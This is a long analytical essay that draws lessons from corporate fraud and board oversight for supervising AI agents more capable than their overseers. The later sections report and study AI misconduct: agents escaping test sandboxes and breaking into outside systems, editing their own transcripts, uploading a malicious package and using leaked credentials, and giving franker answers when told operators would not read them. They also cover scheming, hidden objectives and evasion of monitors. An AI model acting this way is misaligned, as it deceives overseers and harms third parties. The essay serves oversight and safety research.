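The best-known early evidence supports having outside directors. Beasley (1996), in *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition*, compared 75 companies that had committed fraud with 75 that had not. The companies without fraud had significantly larger shares of outside directors, while having an audit committee made no significant difference. But other researchers found that audit committees were less common among 96 companies that the SEC had pursued for manipulating earnings.

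*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2000) describes a larger review of SEC cases against about 200 companies between 1987 and 1997. Insiders appeared to dominate these companies' boards, and their audit committees rarely met. The review's sponsor later commissioned another, on 347 companies accused of fraud between 1998 and 2007. These companies' boards hardly differed from those of similar companies in size, composition or number of meetings. New rules had made most boards look alike, so the old warning signs had become much less useful.

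The evidence for expertise is somewhat better than the evidence for independence. Researchers compared 159 companies that had restated their earnings with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. The independence of the board and the audit committee made no difference to the likelihood of a restatement. Restatements were less likely if an independent director had financial expertise, and more likely if the chief executive belonged to the founding family. Enron is an exception to the pattern for financial expertise, although one exception is weak evidence against an average.

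Comparisons between companies with different boards are hard to interpret because companies do not get their boards at random. A dishonest chief executive may choose passive directors, and skeptical ones may leave, as Avie Tevanian did at Theranos, so a weak board may partly result from the executive's intentions. Fast-growing, founder-run companies may also have both more insiders on the board and more temptation to exaggerate.

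Researchers also see only the misreporting that is exposed, and a good board exposes a larger share of it. Suppose that among 1,000 companies without expert directors, 100 misreport their earnings and a third of those are exposed, which makes 33 restatements. In a second group of 1,000, expert directors prevent 30 of the 100 cases and expose 60% of the other 70, which makes 42 restatements. A researcher who counted restatements would conclude that expert directors make accounts worse, even though they reduced misreporting by 30%.

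The economists Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas got around part of this problem by studying rules adopted after Enron that forced some companies to add outside directors. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at companies where information was hard to get. This fits both models, since an independent director with no information can only delay decisions or rubber-stamp them. But the researchers measured business performance rather than honesty.

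### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed for boards

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about a month after WorldCom disclosed its fraud. The act regulated auditors and changed the duties of directors and executives.

Every member of a listed company's audit committee must now be independent, which rules out taking consulting fees from the company. The company must also disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. Independence and expertise can conflict. John Wakeham was one of the two trained accountants on Enron's audit committee, but Enron was also paying him $72,000 a year as a consultant, so the new rules would have excluded him. The stock exchanges went further and required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, who must meet regularly without executives.

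Adams and Ferreira warned that more independent directors could hurt shareholders by making chief executives more secretive. They were less worried about audit committees, because these only monitor and do not also give advice.

The act also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must confirm that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud involving managers. Willfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison. Ebbers and Scott Sullivan had already signed false letters to Arthur Andersen, so this requirement might not have stopped them.

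The requirement to certify accounts can matter more to a subordinate. At HealthSouth, a hospital company with false accounts, the chief financial officer, Weston Smith, balked at signing the first certification in August 2002. He eventually signed, but went to the authorities the following year. Prosecutors then charged the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, under the certification rule, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

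Section 404, the most expensive part of the act, requires managers to assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give its own opinion. This might have helped at WorldCom. Breeden found that accounting staff at headquarters could create or erase numbers just by saying that Sullivan or Ebbers wanted it. After replacing Andersen, KPMG (2003) gave WorldCom's audit committee a list of what it considered material weaknesses, which are gaps serious enough to let a major error into the accounts. Andersen had relied on WorldCom's controls and ignored the locked ledger, but an auditor who had to report on those controls in 2001 would have had trouble ignoring it.

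Section 404 would probably have achieved less at Enron, where the controls on Andrew Fastow's partnerships depended on review by directors who had agreed to let him do the deals. The act's simpler ban on most company loans to directors and executives would have had more effect on pay, since it would have prevented both WorldCom's loans to Ebbers and Lay's credit line.

Evidence on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's effects is mixed. Companies with publicly held shares worth less than $75 million could delay complying with section 404, so the finance researcher Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, as Congress intended, but the costs of compliance were high enough to lower the market value of small companies overall. The more cautious earnings are a good sign, but they do not show how many frauds the act prevented.

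The act mostly covers companies with publicly traded securities, so none of these requirements applied to Theranos, although it raised much of its money after the act had been in force for a decade.

### Two later failures

Wirecard, a German payments company, had a different kind of board. German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a separate supervisory board, which appoints and oversees it. In Adams and Ferreira's model, this arrangement is better in some circumstances because the chief executive can seek advice without informing his overseers, but it does not give the overseers any more information. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

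Wirecard's supervisory board had no audit committee until 2019. It made its most useful decision that October, when it hired KPMG for a special audit after the *Financial Times* published documents suggesting that much of the company's business was fake. KPMG reported the next April that it could not verify a large part of the profits. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, then went to the banks that supposedly held the money and learned that the confirmations were false. The directors needed to pay for a check that did not depend on the chief executive, which they could do without out-arguing him, but they did so only after pressure from the press.

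First Brands, an American maker of car parts, was private, so most of the act did not apply to it. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with more than $10 billion in liabilities. One creditor said as much as $2.3 billion had vanished. In November the company, under new management, sued its founder, Patrick James, accusing him of taking hundreds of millions of dollars. It also alleged that First Brands had raised money on invoices that were false or already pledged to someone else. James denied wrongdoing.

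If the allegations are right, a large company could still deceive sophisticated lenders more than 20 years after the reforms. Like Theranos's investors, the lenders had chosen to do business with a company that had no public shareholders and fewer disclosure duties. They could have demanded stronger oversight as a condition of lending. But an audit committee might not have found duplicate invoices, because that would have required comparing several lenders' records.

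### What the directors paid

Former directors of Enron and WorldCom settled shareholder lawsuits in 2005. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million of their own money, about 10% of what they had made by selling Enron shares, and insurance covered the other $155 million. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million themselves, and insurers paid $36 million. The New York pension fund that led the WorldCom case had insisted that directors pay personally. The ten who first agreed to settle were to give up about a fifth of their combined wealth, not counting homes and retirement accounts.

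Payments like these are extremely rare. The law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors of public companies had paid anything themselves, because insurance or the company nearly always covers the cost. The exceptions tend to involve a bankrupt company, too little insurance and directors rich enough to be worth pursuing.

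Thirteen cases in 25 years is about one every two years. With at least 5,000 listed companies, a given board's chance of facing such a payment in a given year was about 1 in 10,000. For a director with $10 million who would lose a fifth of it, the expected cost is $200 a year. Hardly anyone would spend another week reading accounts, or turn down a seat that pays $350,000, to avoid that cost.

However, people do not always judge risks by their expected cost. The WorldCom payments were front-page news, and that might lead a careful person with a large fortune to decline a seat at a troubled company that needs careful directors. A reckless candidate would be less likely to worry. Larger or more frequent penalties could make this problem worse unless courts can reliably tell directors who investigated from those who didn't.

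Damage to a director's career is a more common penalty. Suraj Srinivasan, an accounting researcher, studied companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001. Within three years of the restatement, 48% of outside directors had left companies that had overstated their earnings, compared with 28% at companies that had understated them. Outside directors of the companies that had overstated earnings also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards. Some may have left those companies because the business was failing, or because they had objected and been overruled.

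Directors face these penalties only once a fraud becomes public. Those who expect it to stay hidden, or never suspect it, have little reason to act differently. A director who asks awkward questions can lose their seat much sooner, as Tevanian did after about a year at Theranos.

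## Whether these lessons apply to AI agents more capable than their overseers

Companies now let AI models work for hours with little supervision on tasks such as writing software or testing computer systems. A model that works this way is called an AI agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that overseeing one is a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives work to another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. A board overseeing a chief executive is a standard example. If the argument is right, the failures at Enron, WorldCom and Theranos should hold lessons for overseeing AI agents.

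### How far the analogy holds

An AI developer has more formal authority over a model than any board has over a chief executive. It can refuse to release the model, shut it down or change it through further training. Elizabeth Holmes had enough shareholder votes to replace directors who dismissed her, a power that a model lacks. But a developer that relies on a model's work without being able to judge that work has little basis for deciding when to use its authority.

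A model that has worked for hours has taken many steps that its overseer has not read, much as WorldCom's directors had not read the ledger. A more capable model might also do work that its overseer could not follow even with the full record. None of the three frauds depended on work that was too hard to follow. Any competent accountant who saw WorldCom's entries, for example, could tell that they were wrong.

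Much of the evidence about an agent also comes from the agent. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mainly from a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out having missed more skillful ones. WorldCom's staff also edited the revenue report before Arthur Andersen saw it.

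The analogy between these executives and AI agents is weakest on motive. Bernard Ebbers had lenders to satisfy, and Elizabeth Holmes had a few months of cash left. It is much less clear that an AI model would have goals of its own that gave it a reason to deceive anyone.

### A child hiring a chief executive

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, offered an analogy for how such goals could arise and go unnoticed. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no résumés, references or trusted adviser. Some candidates are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

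The child could ask each candidate for a strategy, but cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. Choosing the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own would mean running the company on an eight-year-old's judgment. A trial period does not help either, because a Schemer will behave well until the trial ends.

In Cotra's analogy, hiring stands for training. Developers adjust a modern AI model millions of times to raise its score on examples, rather than writing its behavior line by line. They judge the result mostly by what it does, so all three types could score well.

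Cotra uses the example of a model that designs drugs to show how a Schemer might develop. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always improves its designs, so it acquires a drive to learn them. Later it becomes capable enough to work out that it is in training and that its trainers want drugs. If it openly pursued physics, they would train that drive away, so it behaves exactly as a Saint would until they can no longer correct it.

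WorldCom's reported line costs are a good example of what a Sycophant would produce, because executives worked backwards from the ratio that analysts wanted to see. But WorldCom's directors were experienced and had lawyers and auditors, and they still failed, so oversight can break down without a large gap in ability between overseers and the people they oversee. The corporate cases are therefore weak evidence of how much worse oversight gets when that gap is large.

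Cotra reports that some optimists doubt models will have long-term goals at all, while others expect training to produce honest models more easily than scheming ones. Optimists also expect to practice on weaker systems first. Pessimists reply that there may be only a couple of years between the first real schemers and models too powerful to correct.

### What economists' models can settle

The economist Robin Hanson uses a similar story to argue the opposite. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and suspects that the child does better when the candidates are more capable. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the principal in them typically loses only a modest amount. Hanson thinks anyone who expects disaster from AI agents should have to explain why those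 agents would be so different.

A simple example shows where the two sides part. Suppose an agent gains *g* by cheating, and the principal has a chance *p* of noticing. The principal offers a bonus *w* that a detected cheat forfeits. Honesty then pays when

*p* × *w* ≥ *g*

If cheating is worth $10,000 and the principal has an even chance of noticing, a bonus of $20,000 is enough to deter it. If the chance is 1%, the bonus has to be $1 million. The formula doesn't include the agent's intelligence, and Hanson claims only that smarter agents are no more of a problem "all else equal". But a more capable agent may be better at hiding what it did, which would lower *p*, the chance that the principal notices, and raise the bonus needed.

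Economists have barely studied principals who are less capable than their agents. An extensive literature search in 2020 found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which would be false if an AI agent did something harmful that its overseers had never thought of. Most assume that courts will enforce the contract, which would be false if the agent were too powerful to punish. The models' results also depend heavily on details of the setup. The models are poor evidence that highly capable agents would be safe, though they do not show that such agents would be dangerous.

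Hanson's list of what makes agents hard to oversee is more useful here. It includes actions hidden from other agents as well as the principal, noisy information about results, and easy coordination among agents.

### Copies that may not object

The frauds at WorldCom and Theranos needed many helpers, and some of them objected, including WorldCom's staff in Britain and Erika Cheung at Theranos.

A developer might instead run thousands of copies of one model, with some doing the work and others checking it. If one copy sees nothing wrong with a false entry, the rest may not either. Suppose each of *n* workers has a chance *q* of objecting, and there is a chance *r* that they all act alike. The chance that at least one objects is

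*r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

If each of 20 workers has a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 64% when they decide independently. It falls to 11% if they act alike nine times out of ten.

Copies of a model may behave differently because they work from different instructions and information. Developers can also reward models for reporting one another, which Cotra describes as one of the optimists' hopes. Pessimists answer that approval will not motivate a Schemer, and that Schemers who are collectively more powerful than people would gain more by cooperating with each other. Using another company's model as the checker should reduce the risk, though models trained on similar text may share blind spots.

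### What overseers can do to a model but not to an executive

A developer can give a model the same task thousands of times with the details changed, whereas WorldCom's directors could watch Ebbers run the company only once. If the model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, 5,000 independent runs have a 99.3% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once.

Testing a model works only if it behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Theranos ran its proficiency tests on commercial machines while it tested patients on its own devices, and a model that recognizes a test could similarly behave differently during it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, where a model has less reason to think its actions have no consequences.

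Researchers can also train a model to hide something and then see whether auditors find it. A company could hardly test an auditor like Arthur Andersen this way, because its finance chief would have to commit a real fraud. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works.

These advantages depend on someone using them. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the model's activations. OpenAI also said its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time.

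### Alignment audits with a planted secret

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether an AI model has hidden or unwanted objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether such audits work. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and not to reveal that it did so. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it.

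Three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, attributes their success largely to having samples of the model's training data. The team without that data failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result resembles what happened at WorldCom, where the evidence was in the company's records and not in the board's papers.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment. They chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training a model on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models.

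A second AI model acted as the auditor. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. They repeated the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that had the target continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
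| A helper model that had the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed the false leads. Tools for looking inside the models helped with some targets. For one model, the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that described the model's activations in words. But on the models that the researchers had trained most strongly against confessing, these tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average. The auditor succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had been trained on conversations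 and then penalized for confessing.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors often had the evidence but missed its meaning, which is closer to the failure of Enron's board than to that of WorldCom's. In two thirds of the runs that offered one simple tool, the auditor never used it. In another case, auditors had records of a model growing more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behavior, but they mistook it for flattery.

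Two features of the experiment probably make the auditors look better than they are. Every model had a hidden behavior and the auditor had this information, so the success rates do not measure how often it would wrongly flag a model without one. A single narrow behavior planted on purpose may also leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually in ordinary training. On the other hand, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might use its tools better.

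### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much capability matters. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to stop it, and rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. An overseer rated *G* should beat a deceiver rated *H* with probability

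1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer wins one game in eleven against a deceiver rated 400 points higher. But a model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so the researchers plotted one against the other and fitted lines. They then estimated how an overseer would do against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
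|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a model from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

Other results are more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer gained more from extra ability than the deceiver did. In Backdoor Code the deceiver gained more, but only because stronger models more often wrote flawed programs that worked; they were no better at hiding the flaws.

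The estimates in the table already allow for an overseer that gets help. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Suppose the target is 400 points ahead of the overseer, and the overseer's role gives it a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally able. Overseeing the target directly then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three models in between, all four steps succeed only 52% of the time. If the overseer's role carries no advantage, adding a model halfway lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

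At Enron, the law firm relied on Andersen, and Andersen relied partly on Enron. A chain of AI overseers needs at least one model that people have good independent reasons to trust.

Engels and colleagues also consider the case where a single oversight failure means losing control for good. If each round of oversight has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of getting through 12 rounds is 28%. At WorldCom, repeated checks favored the overseers. If each quarter's checks had a 10% chance of catching the fraud, it had only a 28% chance of lasting 12 quarters. The board could miss the fraud in one quarter and still catch it in a later one, though investors would have lost more money by then.

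The games differ greatly from real oversight. The models deceived because the researchers told them to, not for reasons of their own. They date from early 2025 or before, and the results for large capability gaps are extrapolated from the fitted lines rather than taken from actual games.

### Detecting lies from the inside

WorldCom's directors could not tell from the way Scott Sullivan spoke that he was lying. With AI models, researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical test for activation patterns that tend to accompany false statements.

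In *Did you lie?*, a study for Britain's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two probes and two other lie detectors. In the easier test, they instructed 31 models to lie or be honest about trivia that the models answered correctly without such instructions. In the harder test, they used 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One of these models assumed that every user was a woman. It wrote in its private reasoning that it knew the user's gender, and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but denied knowing the gender when asked.

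The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 50%. When the researchers told models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On models trained to lie, the probes and a detector based on answer probabilities fell from 81–85% to 50–65%. The best of these three reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.

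Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 82% at detecting lies. If lies were rare, this detector would still raise many false alarms, as Beneish's score does with fraud. If one answer in 100 were a lie and the detector correctly classified 82% of lies and 82% of honest answers, about 96% of the answers it flagged would be honest.

Even the 82% partly reflects the study's design. Cooney and colleagues had to show that their models were lying, because a model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it. They therefore chose models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favors a detector that reads the reasoning. Any test of this kind can include only lies that somebody has found a way to confirm. Research on corporate fraud has the same limitation, since it covers only frauds that came to light.

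*SynthDeception* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, has better results. It reports that probes can outperform leading AI monitors at detecting deception and sabotage in simulated tasks. Those monitors saw only the agents' actions, so the finding does not conflict with the good score for reading a model's reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a way to put a model's activations into words. One model writes a description of the activations, and another tries to rebuild them from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry real information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Auditing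 agents with this tool could also uncover a planted objective without seeing the training data, which the fourth team in Marks's experiment had not managed. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent one may be wrong. The researchers supported their Opus 4.6 findings with other methods.

Such tools matter more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

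Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to explain fully how models work, but it now prioritizes research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehave, and Lindsey wrote that the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As Henry notes, the team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

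### Which corporate lessons carry over

The lesson that applies best to AI is that overseers should get evidence the agent did not write. Cynthia Cooper asked for invoices, and federal inspectors demanded Theranos's raw data. The equivalents for AI are training data, activations and logs that the agent cannot edit. Overseers can also withhold approval until they get this evidence. Theranos's directors could have done this before approving Holmes's supervoting shares, and a developer can refuse to release a model that its auditors have not been able to examine.

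The inspectors who arrived unannounced at Theranos found problems that staged demonstrations had hidden. Testing an AI agent by surprise is also useful, but it is harder because the model may recognize an artificial task from its wording. Tests built from real work should be harder to recognize.

Recruiting more expert overseers will work for only so long if the models keep improving, so people will need AI to help them check AI, as the Hugging Face investigators already did. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents' transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, and that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyze the evidence. The investigators then had to ask how they could know that the models' reports were true. They could check a sample by hand, as a financial auditor does, but a sample will usually miss something that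 happened only once. It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluators, as it did with Andersen.

The rewards and penalties used to influence people are poorly suited to AI agents. Whistleblower rewards, lost directorships and prison sentences work on people because they have careers and savings. Some models may respond to incentives, but nobody should assume that the penalties that deter a finance chief will also deter a model.

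Unlike a board, the overseers of an AI model can retrain it when they catch it deceiving them, but retraining carries a risk that dismissing an executive does not. Cotra points out that penalizing bad behavior after discovering it might make a model honest or might teach it to hide the behavior better. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately produced the second result. When they penalized confessions, the models kept their hidden behaviors and became harder to audit. Developers who retrain a model after a failed audit therefore need to test it again with methods they did not use in the retraining.

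## How independent the evaluators of AI systems are

The companies Arthur Andersen audited paid its fees, and WorldCom's finance staff decided which records the auditors could see. The outside groups that test AI models are in some ways more dependent on the companies whose work they examine. A listed company must have an auditor, but in the United States an AI developer can generally decide whether to let outsiders examine its models, whom to invite, what to show them and how much they may publish.

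### Who pays

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It took no payment for its six days at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It also did not charge Anthropic for a longer study, from August to October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on that study for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

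METR would not lose fees by criticizing a developer, but it could lose access, which would leave it with much less to publish.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more familiar conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic chose it as an embedded evaluator, which works inside the company with about the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, though it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

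Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the evaluations, could come to depend on Anthropic far more than its parent does. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its own sales. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture its whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. By Coffee's old rule of thumb, a client that small should not compromise Accenture's judgment, but Enron also provided only a small share of Andersen's revenue.

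A government, rather than the developer, can pay the evaluator. Britain funds the AI Security Institute, which found during its own testing that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. When the institute reported the incident on August 4, Anthropic had no fees to withhold in response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the incident.

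### Who can publish an unwelcome finding

METR accepted terms for one review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only some wording and improved a method, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

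A veto over publication distorts the public record even if a developer seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20 of 100 reviews, and developers block half of those 20 reports. Readers see 90 reports, 10 of them unfavorable, so the problem rate looks like 11% instead of 20%.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

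When METR published its study of Anthropic's research speed in November, it stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, unlike WorldCom's audit committee, which did not know about the gaps in Andersen's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the cuts made the study harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

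That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous, but a company with something to hide could also use it. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report stated this with less certainty, and METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic let that criticism through, which suggests that it was not only protecting itself from embarrassment. A rule that accounts must "fairly present" a company's position is meant to address figures like this one, which are literally accurate but can mislead.

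METR has published other findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

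These reviews make outright capture look unlikely. They are weaker evidence that outside review works across the industry, because Anthropic invited the reviewers, and a developer can avoid bad reviews by inviting nobody. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) also limits how much of METR's inside knowledge can reach the public, because it requires staff to base any comments about a developer on public information.

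*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the blogger SE Gyges (2026), argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and also objects that its staff is small. The most important objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Elizabeth Holmes could dismiss Theranos's directors, and their experience suggests that people who can be dismissed may stop asking questions, although METR's record so far shows that it still asks them.

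### Anthropic investigates its own models

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine and was told it had no internet access, but the testing partner had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic first described the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated.

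Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the models' behaviour to two faults. The models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic admitted it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

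In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation.

Researchers tested that reasoning by showing each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. The researchers then reran the incident from the moment before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in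 roughly 45% of reruns. It abandoned its original route only when a line of output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet.

The model also gave different answers to different audiences. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply. The researchers found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

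Anthropic replaced a mild explanation with a harsher one and added that its audits before release had failed to warn it of such severe misbehavior, which a company writing to protect itself would be unlikely to do. Still, outsiders can check only part of the account. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can see what that model did and wrote. It kept private the transcripts of the other six runs and the training data it searched without finding a root cause. Readers also have to trust its statement that it found no other incidents as bad.

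That assurance rests on a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, also by an AI agent, had missed a whole set. Anthropic discovered the gap, and with it the fourth incident, a break-in, while gathering transcripts to give to METR for an outside review that had not yet begun.

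Anthropic's agreement with METR covers eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information, whereas Andersen had no comparable access at WorldCom.

### AI models as judges

Nobody can read 9.2 million transcripts, so investigators use AI models to read them, and how well this works depends on the question. METR used its free allowance from Anthropic mostly to analyze data, so Claude models probably helped assess how fast Claude models were improving.

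In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge whether a piece of safety research is worth doing, which is much harder to verify than finding a web address in a transcript. Experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety experiments, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals on which they had strong preferences. The team estimated that a human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

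Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other newer models scored close to chance. The test has only 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20. That means the test cannot rank these models reliably, and even Fable 5's score could be partly luck. Still, the results give a developer little reason to let any of these models decide which safety work matters.

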